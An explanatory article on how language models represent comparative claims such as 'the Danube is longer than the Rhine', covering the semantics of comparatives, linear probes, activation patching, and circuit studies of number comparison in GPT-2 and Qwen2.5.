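# How language models represent comparisons, and whether their answers match

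## What does a comparative sentence claim, and how can one look for it inside a model?

A comparative claim is a statement that one item has more or less of some property than another, such as that one city is older than a second or that one laptop is lighter than another. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often make such claims. Checking whether the claims are right is fairly easy, but finding out how the model reaches them is harder. A model might hold separate information about each item and work out the comparison from that, or it might hold the comparison itself. In either case, its answers may not match the information it holds.

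The sentence *The Danube is longer than the Rhine* will serve as the main example. It is true, since the Danube is about 2,850 km long and the Rhine about 1,230 km. Its meaning is less obvious, and linguists and logicians have given several accounts of it. These accounts involve different components, so anyone who searches a model for a comparison has to decide which components to search for.

### Three analyses of "longer than"

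The most common account in formal semantics compares two degrees. A degree is a point on a scale, and Solt (2014), in *Measurement scales in natural language*, takes a scale to consist of a set of degrees, an ordering on them and a dimension such as height or length. A measure function then assigns each object its degree. If length(x) is the function that assigns a river its length, the sentence comes out as

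length(Danube) > length(Rhine)

Morzycki (2013), in *Comparatives and Their Kin*, gives the same formula for height: x is taller than Clyde when tallness(x) > tallness(Clyde). The formula extends to "The Danube is 1,620 km longer than the Rhine", which is true when the Danube's length is at least the Rhine's length plus 1,620 km.

However, Solt points out that the plain comparative requires only an ordinal scale, meaning one whose points have an order but no meaningful distances between them. "1,620 km longer" requires meaningful distances, and "twice as long" also requires a true zero. So a system could get every plain river comparison right using only a ranking of the rivers by length, without representing any length in kilometres.

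The "A-not-A" analysis puts a hidden negation in the sentence. Seuren (1973), in *The Comparative*, analysed "John is taller than Bill" as: there is an extent e such that John is tall to e and Bill is not tall to e. Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka (2025), in *Implementing a Logical Inference System for Japanese Comparatives*, use the same analysis in modern notation, which for the two rivers gives

∃d [long(Danube, d) ∧ ¬long(Rhine, d)]

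In words, there is some degree d such that the Danube is long to degree d and the Rhine is not. "Long to degree d" means at least that long, so d can be any length above 1,230 km and up to 2,850 km, such as 2,000 km. Schwarzschild (2008) bases his survey of the field, *The Semantics of Comparatives and Other Degree Constructions*, on the same idea of a threshold.

Seuren's evidence for an unpronounced "not" in comparatives is grammatical. Words like "any" and "ever" normally need a negative setting or a question, but they also occur after "than", as in "longer than any canal will ever be". French speakers put an extra negative particle in the same place (*plus grand que je ne pensais*, "taller than I thought"), and some English dialects use "nor" for "than". This is decent evidence about grammar, but not about how a brain or a neural network stores a comparison.

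By itself, the A-not-A formula allows the Danube to be long to 2,000 km but not to 500 km, in which case each river could be longer than the other. Mikami and colleagues therefore add an axiom, the Consistency Postulate, which they trace to the linguist Ewan Klein: if x has some degree of a property that y lacks, then x has every degree of it that y has. With this axiom, the formula gives the same result as comparing the two lengths for any pair of rivers.

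Finally, "longer than" may have no inner structure at all:

longer(Danube, Rhine)

A comparative sentence may claim a primitive relation between two things, one that doesn't depend on degrees. Seuren reports that logicians such as Russell, Strawson and Reichenbach described comparatives as transitive relations and saw no further problem. He thought this inadequate for grammar. But Klein (1980), in *A Semantics for Positive and Comparative Adjectives*, gives a serious argument that degrees depend on the relation rather than the reverse. He criticizes a theory by Max Cresswell in which Bill's degree of tallness is the set of all things neither taller nor shorter than Bill. To assemble that set, one must already know what is taller than what, so using degrees to explain "taller" is circular. Klein adds that one would have to compare Bill with everything there is before saying whether he is taller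 than Tom, when standing the two side by side would be enough.

The objection works against degrees built in Cresswell's way, but it has less force against theories that take degrees as basic, including several in Solt's survey. Rivers are also an awkward case for the objection, because geographers compare the Danube and the Rhine by measuring each one and comparing the numbers, rather than by laying one beside the other.

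Klein started from the plain adjective "long" and from comparison classes, the groups of things against which speakers judge whether something counts as long. On his account, the Danube is longer than the Rhine if there is some comparison class in which the Danube counts as long and the Rhine does not. The two rivers by themselves form such a class. The comparison is therefore built from two yes-or-no claims, one about each river, without degrees or a primitive relation.

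Philosophers have long disagreed about whether comparisons reduce to facts about each item. *The Metaphysics of Relations* (Marmodoro, 2015) interprets Aristotle as holding that "taller than" reduces to properties of the individual things. This debate doesn't settle how a neural network encodes comparisons, because an engineer could build a network on any of these plans and get the same answer about the Danube. Deciding between the rival hypotheses about encoding therefore requires evidence from inside the model.

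### Longer does not mean long

"The Danube is longer than the Rhine" leaves open whether either river is long. Klein points out that "an" is a longer word than "a", though nobody would call it a long word. Unlike the comparative, the plain adjective requires a standard. On the degree account, "the Danube is long" means length(Danube) > standard, and the standard depends on the comparison class. The Danube is a middling river next to the Nile and the Amazon, each over 6,000 km, but it is still longer than the Rhine.

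Models have wrongly treated a comparative as if it implied the plain adjective. In May and June 2025, Mikami, Matsuoka and Yanaka tested GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3.1, some with extra training on Japanese, for *Can Large Language Models Robustly Perform Natural Language Inference for Japanese Comparatives?* (2025). Some problems gave a premise of the form "Taro is heavier than Hanako" and asked whether "Taro is heavy" follows. The correct label is "unknown", but the models often answered yes. The researchers suspect that the overlap in words misled them. The sentences overlap more in Japanese than in English because the adjective *omoi* has the same form in both, so removing "than Hanako" from the premise leaves the hypothesis. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 both date from 2024, so the result is more useful as an example of the error than as a guide to current systems.

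With some adjectives, the comparative does imply the plain form. If the floor is wetter than the table, there is some water on the floor, so the floor is wet. Mikami and colleagues kept such adjectives out of their templates, and similar tests should too.

### The logic a representation must respect

A vector that separates true comparisons from false ones on a list of rivers might still be a poor representation of "longer than", because a good representation must also be consistent with the logic of that relation.

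Comparatives are asymmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relations defines a relation R as asymmetric if, whenever x bears R to y, y does not bear R to x. For example, if the Danube is longer than the Rhine, the Rhine isn't longer than the Danube. A model that merely associated "Danube", "Rhine" and "longer" with one another could not distinguish the first claim from the second.

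They are also transitive. The Danube is longer than the Rhine, the Rhine is longer than the Thames (about 346 km), so the Danube is longer than the Thames. The three analyses pay different prices for this. If lengths are numbers, asymmetry and transitivity come free with the ordering of numbers. On the A-not-A analysis they follow from the Consistency Postulate:

- **Asymmetry.** Since the Danube is longer than the Rhine, it has every degree of length that the Rhine has. For the Rhine to be longer as well, it would need a degree that the Danube lacks, and there isn't one.
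- **Transitivity.** Some degree d belongs to the Rhine and not to the Thames. The Danube has every degree the Rhine has, so it has d. The Thames lacks d, so the Danube is longer than the Thames.

With a primitive relation one simply has to stipulate both. A bare list of stored pairs guarantees neither.

For any two rivers, either one is longer or they are exactly equal in length. Many comparisons lack this property. Klein's example is "clever". Suppose Sue is better with numbers and Dick is better with people. If both skills count and nobody has said how to weigh them, "Sue is cleverer than Dick" may have no truth value. A model that gives inconsistent answers about who is cleverer therefore hasn't necessarily made a mistake, as it would have if it gave inconsistent answers about whether the Danube is longer than another river.

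The converse of "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" is "The Rhine is shorter than the Danube", which makes the same comparison from the other side. Morzycki opens his chapter with a comedian's false report that Florence Nightingale had two afflictions, one leg shorter than the other and also one leg longer than the other. The joke works because each affliction entails the other. Metaphysicians dispute whether "longer" and "shorter" name two relations or one, and Orilia (2022) notes that Russell argued for two and later for one. A network could likewise handle the two words through one internal variable or through separate ones. Either way, if it represents the comparison properly, it can't accept one sentence and reject its converse.

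Paraphrasing a comparative can change its meaning. Morzycki observes that "one leg not as short as the other" spoils the joke because it implies that the legs are short, which "shorter than" does not.

Negation is the property that people most easily get wrong. "The Danube is not longer than the Rhine" doesn't mean that the Danube is shorter. It means that the Danube is shorter or equal:

¬(length(Danube) > length(Rhine)) ⇔ length(Danube) ≤ length(Rhine)

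For any two rivers A and B, the possibilities look like this.

| Sentence | A exceeds B | A equals B | B exceeds A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is longer than B | true | false | false |
| B is shorter than A | true | false | false |
| A is shorter than B | false | false | true |
| A is not longer than B | false | true | true |

The last two rows differ only in the middle column. Two real rivers almost never have the same length, so "not longer" and "shorter" have the same truth value for nearly every pair, and a model that confused them would score almost as well as one that didn't. An experimenter has to include ties deliberately to detect the confusion.

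### What a sentence takes for granted

Negation leaves some of a sentence's content unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) defines a presupposition as information that speakers mark linguistically as taken for granted, as opposed to the main content of what they say. Mikami and colleagues use the example "John knows that Bob ran", which conveys that Bob ran, as do "John does not know that Bob ran" and "Does John know that Bob ran?" An ordinary entailment doesn't normally survive negation or questioning. For example, "The Danube is longer than 2,000 km" entails that it is longer than 1,000 km, but "The Danube is not longer than 2,000 km" does not.

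Mikami and colleagues give the sentence a pair of meanings, the main content and the presupposition, and apply negation only to the main content. Treating the presupposition as one more conjunct, as in "John knows it and Bob ran", fails under negation, because the negation of "P and Q" is "not P or not Q", which allows for Bob not having run. "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" doesn't presuppose that the Rhine is long, although certain other comparative constructions do carry that kind of presupposition.

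### From words to hidden states

Before a language model processes a sentence, a small program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Danube" may be one token or several. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest of the Llama models in the Japanese tests, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

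The vector that a model computes at one token and one layer is a hidden state. A layer doesn't replace the hidden state that arrives from below. It adds to it, in two steps:

h′ = h + (output of the attention heads)

h″ = h′ + (output of the MLP)

The residual stream is the running sum at each token position. Each part of the model reads from it and writes back into it, so information written by an early layer can stay there until a much later layer uses it.

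Attention heads move information between positions. A head at the token "Rhine" computes a weight for that token and for each earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens, and adds the result to the stream at "Rhine". This can bring information about the Danube to a position where the model also has information about the Rhine. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

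In models of this kind, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and earlier ones. In "The Danube is longer than the Rhine", the hidden state at "Danube" may carry the Danube's length, but it can't carry the comparison, because the Rhine hasn't been mentioned yet. If the model represents the comparison as a single unit, it must do so at "Rhine" or later.

### Probes and patches

A probe is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a property from hidden states. Suppose someone collects the hidden state at the last token of 1,000 river names, together with the true lengths. A linear probe predicts length as a weighted sum,

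predicted length = w · h + b,

where h is the hidden state and w and b are numbers that the researcher fits on, say, 800 of the rivers. The other 200 serve as the test. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the first river in a sentence is the longer one, the researcher turns the same weighted sum into a probability. Researchers like probes to be linear because a more powerful probe might compute the answer for itself, in which case its success would tell them about the probe and not about the model.

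A probe that does well on rivers it never saw in training shows that the hidden state contains information about length in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the model uses that information. A probe may well also be able to recover from the state at "Danube" which capitals the river passes through, which is irrelevant to a question about length. A "length" probe may also partly detect fame, because long rivers tend to be famous. Testing on new rivers doesn't fix this if fame and length are correlated there as well. Rivers that are famous but short, like the Thames, are more informative.

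Activation patching gets at use. The researcher replaces part of a model's hidden states with those from another prompt and looks at whether the answer changes. With the rivers it could go like this:

1. Run the model on "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and record how far the score for "yes" exceeds the score for "no".
2. Run it on "Is the Thames longer than the Rhine?", record the same gap, and save the hidden state at "Thames" in some layer, say the tenth.
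3. Run the first prompt again, but overwrite the tenth-layer state at "Danube" with the saved one, and let the later layers carry on from there.

If the answer moves from yes to no, the state at that place was feeding the answer. A convenient measure is the fraction

(patched gap − first gap) / (second gap − first gap),

which is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it has the full effect of changing the river in the prompt. By repeating this for every layer and token, or for single attention heads and neurons, a researcher can map where the relevant information sits and where it goes. Both methods require access to the hidden states, so outside researchers use them on open-weight models, whose parameters the developers have published, and can't use them on a model like GPT-4o.

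A successful patch shows that the model uses something in the state it replaced, but not necessarily length, since the patch also carried over the Thames's name, its country and whatever else the model had stored there. Narrower patches, which swap only one direction in the vector, help with this. Failed patches are also hard to interpret, because a second pathway may carry the same information and compensate for the one that the researcher disturbed. Some successful patches are uninformative. For example, patching the final token after the last layer always changes the answer to match the other prompt, because by then the hidden state fixes the next-token scores.

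## What evidence would tell a two-part encoding from a single relation?

Probes and patches help distinguish hypotheses only if the hypotheses predict different results, and for comparisons the predictions overlap more than one might expect. A model that has just read "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" could represent the comparison in at least four ways. In a two-part encoding, the model stores separate information about each river, as two values or two plain claims, and can work out the comparison from them. In a relational encoding, it uses a tag or a pair of roles to represent how the rivers stand to each other in a single representation.

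### Values, claims, tags and roles

The simplest candidate is two values, one for each river's length, stored in kilometres, as logarithms or as ranks. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, found that models store some single facts as values like these. Properties such as birth years lie along a few directions in the hidden states, and moving a state along one of these directions steadily raises or lowers the number in the model's answer.

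The model might instead hold two plain claims, "the Danube is long" and "the Rhine is not long". This applies Klein's account of comparatives to hidden states, and its weakness is that it depends on the standard for "long". If "long" means over 1,000 km, both rivers are long and the claims don't show which is longer. The standard has to fall between the two lengths, and the model can't choose such a standard before it has read both names. A model could also hold many claims about each river (over 500 km, over 1,000 km, over 1,500 km), but enough of these would amount to storing the river's length in another format.

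A tag represents the relation as a property of one item, so the model attaches "longer than the Rhine" to "Danube" much as it might attach "flows through Vienna". Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, call this attribute tagging. A hidden state can't reflect later words, so the tag in the river sentence would have to be "shorter than the Danube", attached to "Rhine". "Danube" could get its own tag only if it were mentioned again later.

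Roles keep the relation apart from the names. There is a role for the longer item and a role for the shorter one, and any pair of names can fill them. Qin and colleagues call this identity–structure binding. In its simplest form the hidden state is a sum,

h(Rhine) ≈ name(Rhine) + role(shorter),

and the role vector is the same whichever river fills the role.

With only two items, it is very hard to tell a role, such as "the longer of these two", from a plain claim whose standard depends on the pair, such as "long by the standard of these two", because they mean the same thing.

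### Why a successful probe doesn't settle it

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on the hidden state at the second river's name to predict whether the first river is longer, and the probe is right 99% of the time on new rivers. This result would not be enough to show that the model represents the relation "longer than".

Imagine a model that holds nothing but the two lengths, each along its own direction:

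h = y₁v₁ + y₂v₂

Here y₁ and y₂ are the lengths of the first and second river, and v₁ and v₂ are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. This is close to the form that Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, report for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, when it compares two numbers in a prompt. In thousands of kilometres, the river sentence gives

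h = 2.85v₁ + 1.23v₂.

Now take the probe w = v₁ − v₂, which weights the first length +1 and the second −1. Since v₁ · v₂ = 0, the result is

w · h = 2.85 − 1.23 = 1.62.

The result is positive, so the probe classifies the first river as longer. When the Rhine comes first, the result is −1.62. The probe classifies every pair of rivers correctly, including pairs that were not in its training data. It can do this even though h contains no relation, because the probe itself does the subtraction.

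With other weights, the probe reads other relations from the same vector. Weights of +1 and +1 give the total length, 4.08. Weights of +1 and −2 give 0.39, which is positive because the Danube is more than twice as long as the Rhine. Infinitely many relations can be decoded this way from a state that stores only two numbers, so successful decoding doesn't prove that a model stores a relation.

Any scale that rises with length works if it is the same for both rivers. The two directions must differ, but they needn't be at right angles. If both lengths lay along a single direction v, the state would be 4.08v in either order, and no probe could recover which river was longer. The same subtraction works for plain claims. If "long" counts as 1 and "not long" as 0, the first river's value minus the second's is 1 only when the first river is long and the second isn't.

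Ties are a better target. Suppose the hidden state is a sum of two parts, one for each river, and let each part be as complicated as you like. A linear probe's score is then also a sum, a(first river) + c(second river). Take two rivers of 500 km, P and P′, and two of 900 km, Q and Q′. A probe for "these rivers are equally long" should give positive scores to the pairs PP′ and QQ′, and negative ones to PQ′ and QP′. But

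score(PP′) + score(QQ′) = a(P) + c(P′) + a(Q) + c(Q′) = score(PQ′) + score(QP′),

and the same total can't be both positive and negative. So if a linear probe reliably detects ties between new rivers, the state must contain something beyond two separate parts. It still might not be anything the model uses, since nonlinear layers can leave mixtures of this kind as a by-product.

Another approach is to compare a probe for the relation with probes for the values. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, did this for seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using pairs of numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They trained some probes to decode each number and others to predict which number was larger. When the two numbers were within about 15% of each other, comparing the decoded values was no better than guessing.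 The probes that predicted the larger number directly generally did better, and much better in four of the seven models.

This doesn't quite prove that there is a separate comparison. The value probes used the numbers' own tokens, while the direct probe used the last token of the prompt, where the model may represent the numbers more precisely. However, in the same four models the direct probe also beat a probe that estimated the ratio of the numbers from that last token, so those models had probably computed the comparison by then. Yuchi and colleagues say they didn't test whether the models used the result.

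### Four tests and their predictions

Patches can provide more evidence because they change one river's information and leave the other's alone. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The Nile is longer than the Amazon", saves the hidden states at "Amazon", and uses them to replace the states at "Rhine" in the original sentence. The researcher then asks whether the Danube or the Amazon is longer. If the model holds values, the new states carry the Amazon's greater length, so the model should answer that the Amazon is longer. If it holds roles, the new states mark the Amazon as the shorter river, so the model should answer, falsely, that the Danube is longer. If it holds a tag, the new states carry "shorter than the Nile", which doesn't compare the Amazon with the Danube. Qin and colleagues use this design in their mosaic experiments.

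For invented rivers with no known lengths, values and roles may be impossible to tell apart. If a model assigns the made-up length 2 to the longer river and 1 to the shorter one in every prompt, it has in effect created a "longer" role and a "shorter" role.

Researchers can also swap the items. If the prompt only names the Rhine first, a model that stores values, claims or roles will still answer correctly, but one that tags a single river should have more difficulty with questions about the other. A more revealing test swaps the information inside the model. The researcher puts a third river in the longer position in one prompt and the shorter position in another, then subtracts the second hidden state from the first. This cancels the river's name and leaves a "swap vector", which the researcher subtracts from the Danube's hidden state and adds to the Rhine's. If the model stores roles,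 the same vector should reverse the comparison for every pair.

If the encoding holds values, whether the answer flips depends on the gap between them. If the third river was 900 km long in one prompt and 400 km in the other, the vector represents 500 km. Subtracting it from the Danube's length and adding it to the Rhine's gives 2,350 km and 1,730 km, so the Danube is still longer. The answer flips only if the vector represents more than 810 km, half the original gap.

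Adding the Thames as a third river separates roles from plain claims, because a single standard can't put three rivers in order. It also shows whether the model reads the answer off an order or chains statements together. Suppose each place in the order carries independent random error of size σ. The chance of ranking two items correctly is then

Φ(d / (σ√2)),

where d is the distance between them and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance rises with distance, so the Danube and the Thames are easier to rank than either of them and the Rhine. A model that links neighbouring statements one by one, and gets each link right with probability p, completes a chain of d links with probability p^d. At p = 0.95 that falls from 95% for one link to about 74% for six. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, use these opposite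 distance effects to tell the two strategies apart. Roles are compatible with either effect, since a model could store pairwise links and join them when a question comes, or work out each item's place in advance.

Finally, a researcher can test a probe on unseen pairs. A hundred rivers make 4,950 pairs, so if the researcher holds out random pairs, nearly every river still appears in training. The probe can then get most of the held-out pairs right by learning that the Danube is usually the longer river and the Thames usually the shorter. Holding out whole rivers is much safer.

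| What the model holds | Amazon's states replace the Rhine's | Swap vector from another river | The Thames joins | Probe tested on new rivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two values | Amazon is longer | Works only if worth more than half the gap | Danube–Thames follows directly and is the easiest pair | Succeeds, and its score grows with the gap |
| Two plain claims | Danube is longer if the pair sets the standard; no verdict if a fixed standard makes both long | Works if it turns "long" into "not long" | One standard can't order all three | Fails when a fixed standard puts both rivers on the same side |
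| A tag | Amazon is shorter than the Nile; nothing about the Danube | Fails, because the tag names the wrong river | Danube–Thames requires joining two tags | Fails, unless tags share a common "longer than" part |
| Roles | Danube is longer | Works for any pair | Danube–Thames follows from joined links or from places worked out in advance | Succeeds, with similar scores for small and large gaps |

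These predictions are for pure cases, and a real model may well mix them. The last column is the least useful for distinguishing values from roles, because both predict success and differ only in how the probe's score varies.

Another test applies to relations that allow exceptions. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (2026) describes a task in which a learner sees neighbouring pairs from a ranking, plus one pair that contradicts it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no values fit, because A's value would have to exceed itself. A learner that gets all three right must be storing something about pairs. The test is fair for "beats" but not for "longer than", which doesn't allow such loops. Psychologists face much the same choice when they study people. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* treats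 learned values for each item and explicit memory as rival explanations.

### Different layers and different sources

A model can pass all the tests for values in one layer and all the tests for a relation in another, because to answer a question about two lengths, it has to find the lengths before it can compare them. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) describes a small transformer, trained to compare attributes of entities, whose lower layers retrieve both values and whose upper layers compare them. Yuchi and colleagues also found that probes could read individual numbers in earlier layers than they could read the comparison. So any claim that a model "uses a two-part encoding" should include the layer.

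How to interpret a failed patch also depends on the layer. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked Llama 3 8B which of two people was born first and shifted the hidden state of the second person along a birth-year direction. This often flipped the answer, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. In later layers, the model may have finished the comparison or may just have copied the birth year to another token, and a patch at the name can't distinguish between these possibilities.

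The source of the comparison matters too. For comparisons recalled from training, storing values takes far less space than storing the relation between each pair, since a thousand rivers need a thousand values but make 499,500 pairs. A model may still have memorized a few often-discussed pairs, such as the Nile and the Amazon. When the prompt gives both numbers, the model can read the values from it. But if the prompt states only that Leo is taller than Max, the model has no heights to retrieve and must either make some up or store the statement in another form.

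This can matter a lot in small networks. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained two-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from an order of seven images. When the order stayed fixed throughout training, the networks generalized to unseen pairs and did better on more distant ones, as we would expect if they gave each item a value. When each prompt brought a new order, the networks learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy its label. They then did no better than chance on unseen pairs without an end item. Training on non-neighbouring pairs fixed this, so the failure came from the training rather than a limit of the architecture.

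Russin and colleagues found a similar split in large open-weight models. They tested the models on familiar facts, such as which country has more people, and on invented orders of people by height. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with distance for the familiar facts and fell with distance for the invented orders. Erasing the direction that encodes rank in Qwen3-32B made its recalled comparisons of US state populations worse, but did not reduce its accuracy after step-by-step reasoning. This is good evidence that recall depends on ranks, but weaker evidence about how hidden states hold a comparison from the prompt, because a model that reasons step by step can write intermediate results into its output.

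The sources can also interfere with each other. Russin and colleagues gave models comparisons that reversed the true order of real items and told them to use only those comparisons. Direct answers were still less accurate than with the true order in 81 of 110 combinations of model and property. A prompt claiming that the Rhine is longer than the Danube therefore tests both recall and reading, so invented names are better for studying reading alone.

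## How does a model compare two quantities it knows or reads?

Researchers have traced almost all the way through a model how it names the larger of two numbers given in the prompt. Because the model doesn't need to recall any facts, this is the easiest setting in which to check whether it starts from two values or from a relation between them. Comparisons of remembered quantities, such as two people's birth years, are harder to trace, and there is less evidence about them.

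### An early circuit in GPT-2

In the first detailed account, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. They gave it sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and looked at which two digits it predicted next, where any number above 32 makes sense. Across 10,000 sentences, GPT-2 put about 82 percentage points more probability on possible end years than on impossible ones.

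They then used path patching to find the parts of GPT-2 responsible. Path patching is a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another along a chosen route, while keeping the component's other effects the same. The replacement inputs came from sentences in which the war began in 1701. If a component normally rules out every year up to 1732, the replacement makes it rule out only the years up to 1701, and GPT-2's predictions get worse.

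The search found a circuit, meaning a small set of components that accounts for most of GPT-2's preference for later years. A few attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the last four MLPs raise the scores of later years. When only this circuit received the original sentence, the difference in probability was still 73 points. When everything except the circuit received it, the difference fell to −37 points, so GPT-2 preferred impossible years. In the MLP that the researchers examined most closely, each neuron could only raise or lower the scores of a fixed pattern of years. No single neuron computed "greater than", but the combined effect of the ten most important ones roughly matched the right answer.

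This skill is narrower than comparing two rivers because the prompt contains only one number. GPT-2 compares that number with every possible continuation at once, so it doesn't store a second value or reach a conclusion about a pair. When the sentence gave the year the war ended and asked for the year it started, GPT-2 used the same circuit and wrongly predicted later years. It handled "later than" and its converse in the same way, which shows that it has a limited understanding of the relation.

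Hanna and colleagues also couldn't show that GPT-2 relied on the order of the numbers. The start years lay in order along a curve in the hidden states, which a comparison could use, but removing the curve's main dimensions changed little. Erasing all the year information that a linear probe could find in the attention heads' output only lowered the difference from 82 points to 65. They concluded that the mechanism lay somewhere between memorization and general arithmetic.

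A later re-analysis makes GPT-2's method look a little more like memorization. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a substitute for GPT-2's MLPs, built from features that are easier to interpret than neurons. One feature affected the predictions only when the last two digits of the start year were between 06 and 14, and another only when they were 11. These features resemble entries in a lookup table. But Goodfire chose them using a single prompt, about a war that began in 1711, and a search like that tends to find features that specialize in numbers around 11.

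### From two numbers to one verdict in Qwen2.5

Hindupur and colleagues provided the missing causal evidence in September 2026, using a larger model and a task with two numbers. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 3,584 numbers, one worked example ("The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12") and then an unfinished sentence of the same form. The model answers correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers, so the study examines how it succeeds and can't explain its mistakes on harder comparisons.

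To see how the model represents the numbers, the researchers collected hidden states for 2,000 ordered pairs, made up of 1,000 random pairs in both orders. They describe the computation roughly as follows:

1. At the first number, layer 13 holds that number's size along one direction, u.
2. At the second number, layer 13 holds the second number's size along another direction, v₂.
3. In layer 14, attention head 14 looks back from the second number to the first and copies its size across, turning it into a new direction, v₁.
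4. The residual stream adds the two sizes together, so both are now available at the second number.
5. MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 compare the sizes and write the result along a single direction, which encodes whether the first or the second position holds the larger number.

After the fourth step, the relevant part of the hidden state is

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers and f₁ and f₂ are functions that rise with them. The researchers fitted logarithmic curves to these functions. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios take up equal distances, so 20 would be as far above 10 as 80 is above 40.

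Turning the first number into a new direction keeps the two sizes distinguishable. The new direction v₁ is almost at right angles to v₂ (the cosine of the angle between them is −0.08), whereas the original direction u lies much closer to v₂. Without the turn, the two sizes would have added together along nearly the same line, leaving little more than their total.

The sum x therefore lies in a plane, with one roughly perpendicular axis for each number, and a straight line across the plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from the rest. A linear probe could read the comparison from x, although, as with the two river lengths, the state would contain only the two values. When Hindupur and colleagues moved the hidden state around this plane, the model's answer switched from one number to the other along roughly the same line, so the position in the plane affects the answer.

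The MLPs use this plane to compare the numbers piecemeal. Each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, one of which passes through a gate. When the gate is nearly shut, the neuron outputs almost nothing. This allows some neurons in layer 14 to compare the two numbers only when they fall within a limited range, while others detect which range the numbers are in. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results, and their response is positive whenever the second number is larger and negative whenever it is smaller. The range-limited neurons resemble Goodfire's narrow features in GPT-2, but the models and methods differ too much to conclude that the mechanism is the same.

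The researchers identified 12 neurons that contribute to the comparison, six in each of the two layers. They estimated how much each of the 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs affected the answer, once for changes to the first number and once for changes to the second. All 12 ranked in the top 20 both times. When the researchers patched the plane but held these neurons at their old values, the patch lost a significant part of its effect.

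### Why the patched model answers 3

One patch shows especially clearly what the comparison produces. Suppose the model reads 60 and 10 in one run and 3 and 10 in another, and a researcher copies the relevant activations from the first run into the second. There are three answers one might expect:

- **10**, if the patch does nothing, since 10 is the larger number in the second prompt.
- **60**, if the patch carries the winning number itself through to the answer.
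- **3**, if the patch changes which position the model treats as the winner, and the model then reads off the number in that position.

The model answers 3, which is wrong but informative. The patch must have carried something about the size of 60, or the model wouldn't have chosen the first position. However, the model uses the size only to make the comparison. It then passes on the chosen position and retrieves the number there from the prompt.

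All the numbers in the experiments had two digits. For example, the model read 99 and 61 in one run and 12 and 61 in the other, and after the patch it answered 12. The researchers report an interchange intervention accuracy for each patch, which is the share of test cases in which the patched model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. They used 400 test cases and counted an answer as a success if its first digit matched the prediction.

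| What the researchers patched | Success when the first number differed | Success when the second number differed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer-13 state at the first number | 7% | not tested |
| Direction u at the first number | 94% | not tested |
| v₁ in the output of head 14 | 46% | 0% |
| v₁ in the residual stream after layer 14's attention | 71% | not tested |
| v₂ at the second number | 0% | 79% |
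| Plane containing v₁ and v₂ | 81% | 95% |
| Whole state after layer 14 | 83% | 99% |
| One direction after layer 15 | 100% | 66% |

After layer 14, the plane does almost as well as the whole state, even with only two of its 3,584 dimensions. This is good evidence for the main claim. The zeros are reassuring too, because a direction that carries the first number shouldn't matter when only the second differs.

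Some of the other results are messier. It is odd that the single direction u succeeds 94% of the time while the whole state that contains it succeeds only 7% of the time. Perhaps the rest of the state carries details of the old number that clash with the digits in the new prompt. But one might also see this if u were a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. The researchers found u with distributed alignment search, a method that adjusts a direction until patching along it has the predicted effect:

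x′ = x + v(v · (x_clean − x))

Here v is the direction, with length 1, x is the state in the run that receives the patch and x_clean is the state in the run that supplies it. The formula replaces only the component of x along v. The researchers acknowledge that a search for successful patches can find one that succeeds for the wrong reason. In one early attempt, a direction fitted to 16 examples worked on all of them but on only 69% of new ones, so they fitted the final directions to 128 examples. Two findings support u. A second search from a different starting point found nearly the same direction, and the component along u tracks the size of the number, although the search didn't select for that.

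Patching v₁ works much better in the whole residual stream than in the output of head 14 alone. This suggests that head 14 is the main component that carries information about the first number, but not the only one.

The claim that patches carry position and not value holds for single directions, but not for the whole layer-13 state at the second number. Single-direction patches score about the same when the whole answer has to be right, while success for the whole-state patch drops from 98% to under 12%. In one case, the researchers copied the state from a run on 55 and 70 into a run on 55 and 33, and the model answered 30. It had switched to the second position and taken the 3 from 33, but the zero apparently came from 70. Qwen reads numbers one digit at a time, so the state at the last digit also carries that digit.

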